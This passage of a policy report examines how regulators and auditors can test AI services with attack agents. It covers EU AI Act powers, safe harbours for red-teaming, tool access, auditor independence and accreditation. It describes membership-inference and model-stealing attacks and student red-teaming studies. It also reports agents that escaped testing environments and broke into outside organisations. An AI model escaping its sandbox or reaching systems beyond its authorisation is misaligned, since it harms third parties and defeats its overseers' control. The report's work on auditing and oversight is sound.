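| 3. High | Years of continuous monitoring with full access, assuming that the monitoring works | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
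| 4. Very high | Evidence designed to hold up even if the company tries to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

An audit of an age-check vendor should cost far less, but the same distinctions apply. If the official tests the service through an account the vendor set up for the audit, the result is at best comparable to the first level, which can't detect intentional concealment. At the second level, auditors confirm that the model they tested is the one in use, for example with a statistical signature. The levels describe trust in the company, so the assessor also needs to report how it checked its own agent.

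Any of these conclusions can go out of date within weeks. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse when one of them changes significantly. A certificate for the age service would then lapse when the vendor replaced the model, even if nobody had found a fault in the new one.

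## Legal powers to test and limits on the tools

Before running any of these tests, the official needs a legal right to attack the age service. A regulator may get that right from a statute. An assessor hired or admitted by the vendor has only the vendor's permission. An outsider, such as a university researcher or a charity, has neither, and usually must accept the same terms of service as any customer. All three could run the same attack agent, but only the outsider would risk a lawsuit just for running it.

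### The EU's power to evaluate general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. A general-purpose AI model, such as the language model underneath the bank's chatbot, can do a wide range of tasks. The chatbot and the age service are AI systems. The European Commission supervises the makers of general-purpose models through its AI Office.

The European Commission's *Article 92* page sets out the AI Office's power to test these models. The Office may evaluate a model if the provider's information isn't enough to judge compliance with the Act, or to investigate a "systemic risk", roughly a danger from the most powerful models that could affect the EU as a whole. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through an API or by other means, including source code. A provider that refuses can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover,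 whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), don't mention attack agents but would suit them well. The Commission can set minimum access speeds, which helps an agent that sends thousands of queries. The provider may not impose constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation", which would presumably rule out an ordinary customer's query limit. Access can extend to the weights, the computers that host the model and everything the provider's own employees can reach.

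The Commission can also order the provider to stop logging the Commission's queries, which prevents the provider from studying the test and preparing better answers. But the provider's log would also be an independent record for checking the agent's report, so without it the Commission would have to keep a reliable log of its own.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and so far the AI Office seems to have used them only to request information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that more than 30 companies received one.

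In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

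If the answers are also insufficient, the Office could then evaluate the model. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to these incidents because it exempts research. If they are right, the Office could still test a model that is on the market, but might be unable to enforce rules about how the company uses a model in the laboratory.

The Office also has few people for this work. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* counts 40 who work on AI safety. An agent that runs routine attacks would save them time, and the rules on evaluations do not appear to prevent them from using one.

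### National authorities and ordinary services

Article 92 doesn't cover the age service, because the service's model only estimates ages. For AI systems, the Act relies on the powers that national market surveillance authorities use to check products such as toys and electrical goods. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, authorities should read "product" in the older law as including every AI system within the Act's scope.

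One borrowed power could be very useful for attack tests. The older law lets authorities acquire samples of a product "under a cover identity" and reverse-engineer them to find breaches (EUR-Lex, 2024), and the AI Act lets them do this remotely. For an ML service, this would presumably mean opening an account under another name and querying the service as an ordinary customer. An official could use such an account to catch a vendor that shows auditors a different model from the one its customers use. Reverse-engineering might also include model stealing.

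But lawmakers wrote this power for physical goods, so a vendor could argue that an account isn't a "sample". Member states can also require an authority to get a court's approval before using it.

The authority must also be looking for a breach of the AI Act, and most services have few duties under it. Most of the Act's technical requirements apply only to "high-risk" systems, those used in certain sensitive areas or in regulated products such as medical devices. But some practices have been illegal for every system since February 2025, including exploiting people's vulnerabilities in ways that distort their behaviour and cause significant harm. A chatbot that pushed customers in crisis to empty their savings might break that rule.

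The age service might be high-risk, because the Act's list of sensitive uses includes systems that infer protected characteristics from biometric data, and age is arguably one. The vendor would probably dispute this. A bank's chatbot that only answers questions about saving is probably not high-risk, but one that assesses customers' creditworthiness would be.

For a high-risk system, Article 74 of the EU AI Act gives authorities "full access" to the training, validation and testing data, as far as their work requires it. A membership test needs some records known to be in the training data and some known not to be, and this access would supply both. Testing data is better than validation data for the second group, because developers use validation data to adjust the model. The Act also requires high-risk systems to have protection against "confidentiality attacks" where appropriate, so the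 test result would be relevant to whether the vendor complies.

Getting the source code is harder. The authority must show that it needs the code to assess compliance, and that it has exhausted the checks based on the provider's data and documents or found them inadequate. An inexpensive but inconclusive attack test might help to show this. Article 74 doesn't mention model weights, so a national authority might have to argue for access to them, whereas the Commission's rules for general-purpose models explicitly include it.

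An amending law, the AI Omnibus, has postponed most of this. It came into force on 27 July 2026, a week before the high-risk requirements were due to start, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under the new dates in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed sensitive areas and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. Article 74 already applies, but the rules that define a high-risk system don't, so an authority probably can't use it to demand training data yet.

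| Power under the AI Act | What it covers | Usable from |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate a model, with access up to its weights | General-purpose models | August 2026 |
| Acquire a system under a cover identity and reverse-engineer it | Any AI system under the Act | August 2026 |
| Order access and explanations | Systems that the AI Office supervises | August 2026 |
| Obtain training, validation and testing data | High-risk systems | Probably December 2027 or August 2028 |
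| Obtain source code if other checks fail | High-risk systems | Probably December 2027 or August 2028 |

An official at CNIL wouldn't have to wait until then, because Article 58 of the GDPR already lets a data protection authority obtain the personal data and information it needs for its tasks, whatever the system's level of risk. This is also the better power for a case about mugshots.

The table has a third row because the Omnibus made the AI Office solely responsible for enforcing the Act on some systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 75* page, these include most systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms. The same age check might therefore come under the AI Office when it is part of Instagram and under a national authority when a small website uses it.

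For these systems, *Article 75a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets the Office enter business premises, question staff, appoint outside auditors and recover its costs from a company that has broken the rules. But the Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, so if it found mugshots in the training data, it might not be able to pass the evidence to CNIL for a data protection case.

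None of these articles mentions automated testing. This probably doesn't matter, because they cover what an authority may obtain and let it choose its methods.

### Assessors with the provider's permission

A hired assessor's right to test comes from a contract. The contract should specify which addresses the assessor may query, which attacks it may run and when, and how many queries it may send. It should also specify who keeps the results and who may publish them.

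An attack agent needs stricter limits than a human tester because it may go beyond its assigned target, as the OpenAI agent did. Suppose an agent testing the age service gets into the systems of the company that hosts the service. The vendor can't give permission on the host's behalf, so the assessor may have committed a crime even though nobody decided to break in. The assessor should block the agent's computer from connecting to any other system, because telling the agent to test only the age service isn't enough.

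A law can require a provider to hire an assessor. In *Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits**, an advocacy group describes measures that three US states enacted in 2026:

| State | Measure | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | SB 315 | Annual independent audits of developers of frontier models, with rules on access and on keeping and publishing the results |
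| California | SB 813 | A state agency to convene working groups on standards for independent auditors |
| California | AB 1405 | A state register of AI auditors, with a ban on unregistered people offering or conducting an AI audit |
| Virginia | HB 797 | A state commission to recommend how to license independent auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027 |

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an audit. Its law covers frontier developers, which build the most advanced models, and focuses on catastrophic risks. It wouldn't require the age service's vendor to check whether its model reveals who has a police record. The Transparency Coalition describes the auditor's job as verifying that a developer follows its safety protocols and the law. An auditor might use a red-teaming agent for part of that, but could do much of it by reading records and interviewing staff. The group's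 summary doesn't mention automated testing in any of the states.

California's register could affect more people. If the law's definition of an AI audit includes an inference attack on an ordinary service, a consultancy would have to register before selling privacy tests that it runs with a purchased attack agent.

The VET AI Act, a Senate bill first introduced in 2024, would also reach beyond frontier models. It would have NIST write voluntary guidelines for testing AI systems, including by outside assessors. These could help someone who audits an age-check vendor, but the vendor wouldn't have to agree to an audit. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would be compulsory, but it would apply only to developers of the most advanced systems and wouldn't cover the age service. Those developers would have to take part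 in a Department of Energy testing programme or face fines of at least $1 million a day.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. A legislature can require an annual audit before anyone has a good test for the risk, and the auditor will still have to sign a report.

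In the EU, some high-risk systems will need approval from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. For systems that the AI Office supervises, the notified body will act on the Commission's behalf but the provider will pay its fees, so it will be somewhere between a regulator and a hired assessor.

### Testing without consent

Suppose a university researcher wants to run InferPilot on the age service without asking the vendor. The terms of service of AI products commonly forbid customers to reverse-engineer the product, bypass its safeguards, collect its answers automatically or use them to train a competing model. Model stealing could break most of these rules.

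The vendor could sue for breach of contract, but it is more likely to close the account. An automated filter can do that within minutes of detecting 20 altered copies of the same photograph, cutting the study short. If the researcher opens another account, the vendor has a stronger argument that the access was unauthorised.

Computer-misuse laws make unauthorised access a crime, but deciding what counts as authorised is difficult. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court narrowed the main federal law, holding that people don't break it just by misusing information they are entitled to access. The ruling probably protects a researcher who sends odd photographs through a valid account. It is less likely to protect one who returns after a ban, or whose agent finds an unsecured server and looks inside.

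In 2022, the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for security research done in good faith. But that policy doesn't prevent a company from suing researchers. It also may not cover a charity that tests whether a chatbot encourages people in crisis to spend their savings, since a chatbot can do that without having a security flaw.

The risk of prosecution is probably small in most of these cases. But a researcher who can't afford a lawyer may still test something else, such as an open model on the university's own computers. The services that the public uses then get less outside testing.

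### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked AI companies to make two commitments to people who test their products in good faith. Companies would promise not to sue researchers who follow their rules for disclosing flaws (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend those researchers' accounts for the testing (a technical safe harbour).

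Companies already give some researchers special access, but they can choose the ones they like. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest letting independent bodies, such as universities, vet researchers in advance. Another option is a fair appeal process for researchers who lose their accounts.

With both protections, the researcher could register through the university and run the membership test without losing the account. If the test found a leak, the researcher would report it, give the vendor an agreed time to fix it, and then publish.

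One objection to a safe harbour is that criminals could pose as researchers. It protects only good-faith conduct, so a blackmailer who used it to identify people with police records would lose the protection, but by then would already have the names. Vetting testers in advance reduces this risk but excludes people without institutional backing, including some very good testers.

A safe harbour also binds only the company that offers it. The company can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, or a person whose photograph the test exposed from suing. Because the company writes the disclosure rules, it could forbid publication until it has fixed the flaw, however long that takes.

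Attack agents make it harder for a company to keep such a promise. In 2024, a company might have expected a researcher to send a few hundred hand-written prompts. An agent can send thousands of queries overnight, and the company's filters can't distinguish them from a malicious attack because both use the same methods. A workable safe harbour for agents would probably need registered accounts and an agreed limit on queries.

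Parts of the proposal have since entered EU policy. In the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing their models or publishing the findings. Evaluators must meet conditions such as not deliberately disrupting the service and following the company's disclosure procedure. The code is voluntary, and this promise applies only to the most powerful models.

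Researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from the law against breaking digital locks so that they could test generative AI for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Office refused in October 2024, partly because it thought most of the obstacles came from terms of service and account bans, which an exemption wouldn't remove.

A researcher who tests the age service therefore has no general protection and depends on whether the vendor has a disclosure policy that covers inference attacks.

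### Keeping the copy secret

A successful model-stealing test leaves the assessor with a partial copy of the provider's product. Wu and colleagues point out that such attacks threaten the owner's intellectual property. InferPilot's copies of the services that sort faces into five races chose the right category 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

Even if the official deletes the copy, anyone with the test log can train another from it. The official keeps this log, a complete record of the photographs sent and the answers received, to show that the test was real. After scoring the copy, the official could delete it, encrypt the log, and publish only the score and a fingerprint of the log. If the vendor disputed the result, a court could order the official to decrypt the log and check it against the fingerprint.

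Answers from the provider's service, like personal data, might also reach the company that runs the agent's language model. The risk is greatest in red teaming, where the attacker model reads every reply. An assessor that used one AI company's model to test a rival's chatbot could give the first company thousands of the chatbot's answers.

The legal protection depends on who does the test. EU market surveillance authorities must respect commercial secrecy. The Commission must consider experts' security arrangements before appointing them to evaluate a model, and the experts must keep sensitive information secure. A hired assessor's duties depend on the contract, which should specify when to delete the copy and who may see the log.

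The legal position is least clear for outsiders. EU trade secrets law generally allows people to reverse-engineer a product they obtained lawfully, unless a contract forbids it. Terms of service usually forbid it, though a court might not enforce every such term.

A regulator can often avoid the problem by not trying to copy the model. Model theft mainly harms the vendor, which has its own reasons to test for it. The official investigating mugshots would need a copy only as a step towards another attack.

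### Who should get the tools

A tool that lets a regulator's lawyer run an inference attack also lets other people without specialist skills run one. InferPilot takes a service's address and description as input, which a thief can supply as easily as an official can.

However, by lowering the skill an attack requires, the tool probably helps model thieves more than blackmailers. A blackmailer who runs a membership attack gets a list of guesses and, like the official, can't tell how many are right. Someone who steals a model can test the copy on faces of known age to see how well it works.

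Wu and colleagues are inconsistent about who can get InferPilot. A footnote on the first page of their paper gives a public address for the source code, but in the ethics section they write that people will have to request access and that "we will manually review applicants' information". They may have changed their minds between the two passages, or may plan to restrict only part of the system. If the full code was ever public, vetting later applicants would achieve little, because anyone could have kept a copy.

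Vetting also causes problems when it works. Someone has to decide whether a small consultancy or a foreign regulator is a genuine applicant, and a research group has no special ability to do that. A vendor accused of leaking data will want to examine the tool used to test its service, because without it the vendor can't easily check the result or show that it has fixed the fault.

PANAME's partners chose to make their library open source. That choice is easier to justify for PANAME than for InferPilot, because the library apparently has no model-stealing attacks and no agent to choose the settings, so an attacker would still need some skill. But anyone can connect an open library to a general-purpose agent. As those agents improve, the difference between releasing attack code and releasing an attack agent will shrink.

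Restricting access to InferPilot makes less sense because attackers have an alternative in ML-Doctor, which already packages the same four attacks. Language model providers could ban users who run attack agents, but InferPilot also completed its tasks with DeepSeek V3.2, which people can download and run themselves. Keeping InferPilot private would slow down some careless amateurs, but probably not a determined criminal.

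The results of a test may need more protection than the tool itself. After a successful audit, the official has a script containing the shadow data, model design and settings that work against a specific service. An attacker with that script could skip the agent's search. The official should share the script only with the vendor until the vendor has fixed the leak.

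## What skill and independence the assessor still needs

Suppose the official now has a capable attack agent, a sample of the vendor's training photographs and the legal power to test the age service. The official trained as a lawyer and has never built a model. How much this lack of experience matters depends on which parts of the audit the agent can do.

### Dividing the audit into tasks

| Task | In the age-service case | What an agent can do | What a person still has to do |
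|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the harm and the attacker | Could a blackmailer find out whose mugshot trained the model? | Suggest harms and attacks | Decide which harms matter and what an attacker would know |
| Obtain access and data | Photographs known to be in or out of the training data | Search public collections, look for differences between the groups | Use legal powers, draw the sample |
| Configure and run the attack | Shadow data, model design, settings, queries | Nearly all of it | Set limits on targets and queries |
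| Judge whether the result is valid | Were the two groups comparable, and did the attack really run? | Recalculate scores, repeat attacks | Decide whether the comparison was fair |
| Interpret the result | Does the leak break the law? | Draft an explanation | Apply the law to the figure |
| Order a remedy | Retrain the model, delete it or restrict access | Repeat the test after the fix | Choose the remedy and defend it |

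InferPilot configures and runs the attack and drafts an explanation of the result. Later agents will presumably do more, but people will still have to do some of the work, however capable agents become. Only someone with legal authority can make the vendor hand over its records, and an official who orders the vendor to delete a model may have to justify the order in court.

A full audit also involves much more than an attack. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) provides a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, questions to ask them, and a rubric for judging their methods and results. An attack might show that the age model leaks mugshots, but the official would have to ask the staff who chose to use them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko (2026) in *Can independent AI auditors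 keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily".

### Whether agents relieve the shortage of specialists

The UK government counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Third-party assessors make up only a small part of it. They struggle to hire people with skills such as machine learning, law and ethics, data governance and technical standards, according to *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap*, the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of the government's plans. Few people can know all of these subjects well. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, which would make the shortage worse.

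An agent that runs attacks would give each specialist more time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a specialist spends ten days on an audit, six of them configuring and running attacks. If an agent takes over those six days, the specialist can do 2.5 times as many audits. In general, if an agent takes over a share s of the specialist's time, the number of audits can rise by a factor of at most

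1 / (1 − s)

This is a large gain for an authority that already has a specialist, but an authority without one still has four days of work that nobody on its staff can do.

Those four days may also grow, because an agent that runs 50 attacks overnight produces 50 results for someone to check. A specialist who sets up an attack by hand will often notice that the shadow data is a poor match, while someone who sees only the score has to go back and look. People also learn to judge attacks partly by running them, so an authority that has agents run every attack may need another way to train its next specialist.

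Hiring a specialist may be easier than it sounds. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the UK AI Security Institute with bringing top technical talent into government for less than private-sector pay. A data protection authority offers less glamorous work, but it might need to borrow a specialist for only a few days per case.

Mistakes in choosing which harm to test for are the hardest to notice afterwards, because a well-run attack on the wrong risk still produces a good report. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most consequential sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI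 hiring tools. The law's scope was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

Attack agents could make all of these problems worse. The attacks in their library take very little effort to run, so assessors will be tempted to run only those. None of InferPilot's four attacks can show whether the age service wrongly turns away adults who look young, which may affect far more people than a leak of training data. A vendor with a low membership score could still advertise that its service had passed an independent audit.

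### Students who audited with agents

The best evidence on how non-specialists work with audit agents comes from Park and colleagues, who built a system for testing a chatbot that recommends products to shoppers. They worked out the division of labour in 15 meetings with three industry practitioners.

One agent suggests messages to send to the chatbot, and the human auditor can use them, edit them or write others. The auditor reads the chatbot's replies without help and decides whether to continue. Afterwards, a second agent, the Detector, flags possible failures for the auditor to confirm or dismiss. Another agent then drafts a report for the auditor to edit. A final agent groups the finished reports automatically, and practitioners decide which findings matter.

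In February 2026, 71 students from one course at an American university tried the system. Most had never done any red teaming. Each spent 12 minutes testing the chatbot with the agents' help and 12 minutes without it, and about half started with the agents.

With the tool's help, the students' average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. Thirty students did better, six did worse, and 35 had no successful attack with or without it. Since about half still had nothing to report, the tool hadn't turned the students into red-teamers, though 12 minutes is very little time.

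With the agents, each student also tried more attack strategies, 3.3 on average instead of 2.5. But the students as a group had already tried every strategy without help, so an official working alone would probably gain more variety from an agent than a large team would. The suggestions may also have taught the students something, since messages they wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time when they had the agents and 4.4% when they didn't. However, six students said the suggestions had narrowed their thinking.

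The students relied heavily on the agents when judging the replies. The Detector flagged a failure in 275 of 310 attempts, and the students recorded the same type of failure in 96% of those cases. They submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports unchanged. One student wrote of working with the agents, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". With the agents, students rated 43% of attempts as high or critical in severity, compared with 14% without them.

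The Detector may have been right when students agreed with it, but some students complained that it flagged harmless replies, and no independent expert checked. Part of the increase in successful attacks may therefore have occurred only because the agents persuaded students to count more replies as failures.

The study's figures are also hard to reconcile. Students kept the Detector's failure type in 264 cases, but only 51 attempts count as successful attacks. Park and colleagues determined which attacks had succeeded by having a language model extract each student's verdict from their comments and final report, and an agent had written most of those reports. It's unclear how many failures the students themselves believed they had found.

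An official with a report from InferPilot would be in a weaker position than these students, because a wrong membership score doesn't look wrong, whereas anyone can see that a chatbot's advice about a propane heater in a closed garage is dangerous. But an official has weeks to work on a case and may have to defend the result, so they would presumably check more than a student does in a 12-minute exercise.

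Park and colleagues distinguish help that gives people material to think about from help that does the thinking for them. The official could apply this by recording a verdict on each of the bank chatbot's transcripts before seeing the judge model's. This takes longer, but the official would then know to recheck the transcripts where the two verdicts differ.

### Why practitioners wanted to test the agents

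In a second study, Park and colleagues interviewed four people who evaluate AI at or with one e-commerce platform. In sessions of about an hour, each described their current work, tried one or two attacks and examined the students' results.

Practitioners disagreed about which failures to deal with first. One started with the most common type, another started with the most severe, and a third would escalate privacy and fairness problems however rare they were. These priorities came from their jobs and their organisations' rules, which an agent can't infer from the transcripts. A regulator's priorities would differ again, since the law sets many of them.

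One practitioner said of the team's work, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents." To do that, the practitioners wanted to know why the agent had suggested a particular message and when its attack strategies were last updated, because an agent with only outdated strategies will make a chatbot look safe. Another practitioner worried that generated attacks "converge upon averages" and so miss unusual behaviour.

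Park and colleagues add that an apparent improvement in the target may only mean that the assessor's detector has changed.

Four people connected with one company can't represent the whole profession, and none of them worked for a regulator. But their worry about shared weaknesses applies to the study itself, because the shopping chatbot and all the agents that tested it ran on versions of Google's Gemini 2.5.

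### Who pays and chooses the assessor

An assessor who hopes for another contract has a reason to write a lenient report. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that claims about the safety of AI systems still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies chose. It proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund assessors so they can be independent.

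A publicly funded assessor is still not fully independent if it needs the company's cooperation. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, the UK AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. An institute in that position may hesitate to publish something if doing so would mean losing access to the next model.

Some assessors depend on companies less than others. In a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, someone from the AI safety group Redwood writes that losing its official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". The official investigating the age service depends on companies even less, because the state pays the official's salary and the law gives a right to the records.

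Assessors can also get too close to the people they assess. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, told Krywko that embedding auditors among a company's staff was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo describes auditors who get a desk and a badge, go to staff drinks on Fridays, and end up having to criticise their friends. But auditors learn who made which decision by talking to staff, so if they keep away, they lose that information.

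In autumn 2026, the personal ties of leading evaluators became a subject of public dispute. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports criticism of METR, which investigated the OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face. A lead outside investigator is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and an Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR. Critics also object to some evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and have long worried about AI.

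METR says it takes no funding from the leading AI companies, and a spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials say the research community has always been small and people from those companies are well suited to evaluating models.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticizes the rules meant to manage such ties. AEF-1, a standard from an association of evaluation groups called the AI Evaluator Forum, has a checklist question on whether anyone working on an evaluation currently works for the provider or a direct competitor. The question doesn't cover jobs that ended last month, past consulting or pending offers. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

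Bak-Coleman's most striking example is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. The checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment even though one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. Bak-Coleman appears to have learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, but a reader who looked only at the checklist would have missed them.

The standard also bars the company under test from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't explicitly bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue as an assessor. No public evidence shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

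The size of the field explains these ties, but Bak-Coleman is right that it doesn't justify leaving them out of a checklist. American heart specialists who write treatment guidelines have a workable rule for a similar problem. A panel member with ties to a company that makes a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. An assessor could likewise let a recent OpenAI employee explain how OpenAI's systems work and leave the verdict to someone else.

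Attack agents might help here by letting more people run the tests. A lawyer at a data protection authority probably has no ties to any AI company and, with an agent, could run some of the tests that now need insiders. But the agent may well run on a model from one of those companies.

### Who supplies the agent's model

The model's supplier can change it, withdraw it or block its use for audits. Usage rules for commercial models commonly restrict attacks on systems without the owner's permission. If the official tests the age service under a cover identity, the law may allow the test, but the official has no permission from the service's vendor to show the model's supplier. An automated filter could close the official's account halfway through the test.

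The conflict is more direct if the bank's chatbot runs on a model from the company that supplies the official's agent, because that company is then helping to test its own model and might be able to watch the test. The official could avoid both problems by running an open model on the authority's own computers, though that model may be less capable.

Even an entirely honest supplier leaves the problem of shared weaknesses. If the chatbot's model sees nothing wrong with a piece of financial advice, a judge model from the same family may not either. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade an audit's independence on separate scales from 0 to 3. Two of them cover control of the assessor and shared technology:

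| Grade | Who controls the assessor | What the assessor's system shares with the one under test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model, prompts, safeguards, tools and hosting |
| 1 | Another team with the same reporting line | A different version of the model, with some shared tools, safeguards or hosting |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the provider pays | At most a cloud service, with a different model family, supplier and tools |
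| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI component, and the assessor gets its data independently |

The third scale grades the evidence by how hard it would be to falsify. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three, because someone who wants an undeserved pass needs only one weak point. An official at a regulator would score 3 for control, but the audit would still get 0 overall if the official's agent used the same model and tools as the bank's chatbot and the official relied on the agent's own summary. When a provider won't say which model it uses, the grade for shared technology can't exceed 1.

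The protocol also requires a named person to sign the opinion, one who has the authority to withhold it. Agents may gather evidence but can't issue the opinion. A signature alone seems a weak safeguard, since the students in the study also formally approved every report.

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate what the grades might mean in practice. They assume that a system misses 10% of faults and that, when an agent uses the same model family as the system, 90% of the agent's misses share causes with the system's. The agent would then catch only about 10% of the faults the system had missed. If the agent uses a model from another supplier, they assume the shared portion falls to 46%, and the agent would catch about 51%.

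In one comparison, an outside firm using the provider's model family finds and reports 8.9% of the missed faults in the worst case, while an internal team with different technology and better evidence finds and reports 51.6%. This suggests that changing the model can matter more than changing who pays. However, all these figures are calculated from inputs that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, including an assumption that the internal team reports 60% of what it finds. If the team reported only 10%, its result would fall to about 8.6%, slightly below the outside firm's.

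Shared technology matters much less for the age service, because an image classifier has little in common with a language model. It could still matter if the vendor had checked its own service with the same attack agent, since the official's agent might then miss a leak that the vendor's check also missed.

### Accrediting people, firms and tools

An official who can't judge an assessor's competence or independence could rely on another body's approval, but little such approval exists yet. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. The UK Accreditation Service, the national body that checks certifiers, hasn't accredited any existing AI assurance certification, according to Burges Salmon.

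The government's roadmap of September 2025 considers three models for improving quality, which PwC's *Building trust in AI* describes as certifying or registering people, certifying processes, and accreditation. In June 2026, the government launched a consortium to start the work, chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing. The trade body techUK leads the consortium's industry group. According to techUK's *DSIT’s AI assurance roadmap takes its next step* (2026), the consortium's first-year tasks are a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information that assessors need from clients, and a certification scheme for professionals would come later.

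The work on information sharing could help with attack tests sooner than certification does. Wiggin (2025), a law firm, reports that the options include technical ways to give auditors access and government-backed guidelines on sharing information. A guideline that vendors should let assessors sample both their training data and the data they held back from training would solve the official's biggest practical problem, if vendors followed it.

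Attack agents add another candidate for accreditation, which is the tool itself.

| What to accredit | What approval could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| People | The assessor knows, for example, why newer photographs make bad non-members | Whether the agent did its work properly |
| Firms | The firm manages conflicts of interest and reviews its reports | A change of agent or model after the approval |
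| Tools | The agent finds planted leaks and raises few false alarms | Whether the user tested for the right harm on suitable data |

Accrediting individual assessors covers the tasks that agents leave to people, such as choosing which harm to examine and judging the data. But one person's certificate can't easily cover all the fields an audit needs, so accrediting firms makes more sense for a whole audit. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from 2025, already sets requirements for firms that certify organisations' AI management. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that it addresses impartiality but not shared models or the reliability of evidence.

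Even large accountancy firms, which have far more experience of regulation than any AI assessor, can leave the effects of their tools unmonitored when approval covers only the firm. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that Britain's audit regulator reviewed the six largest firms and found no formal monitoring of how their automated tools affected audit quality.

An accredited tool would probably be the most useful of the three to the official, because a lawyer can read a firm's conflict-of-interest policy but can't tell whether an agent works. An accrediting body could test each agent on planted leaks, publish the results, and repeat the tests whenever the agent or its language model changed. The roadmap's £11 million innovation fund, which PwC says is for tools and testing methods, could pay for some of this.

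Accreditation has its own conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), who asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" in *Schellman CEO*, runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance. If toolmakers paid the body that tested their agents, that body would have the same reason to be lenient as an assessor paid by the vendor. The clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists proposes might avoid this if toolmakers didn't fund it.
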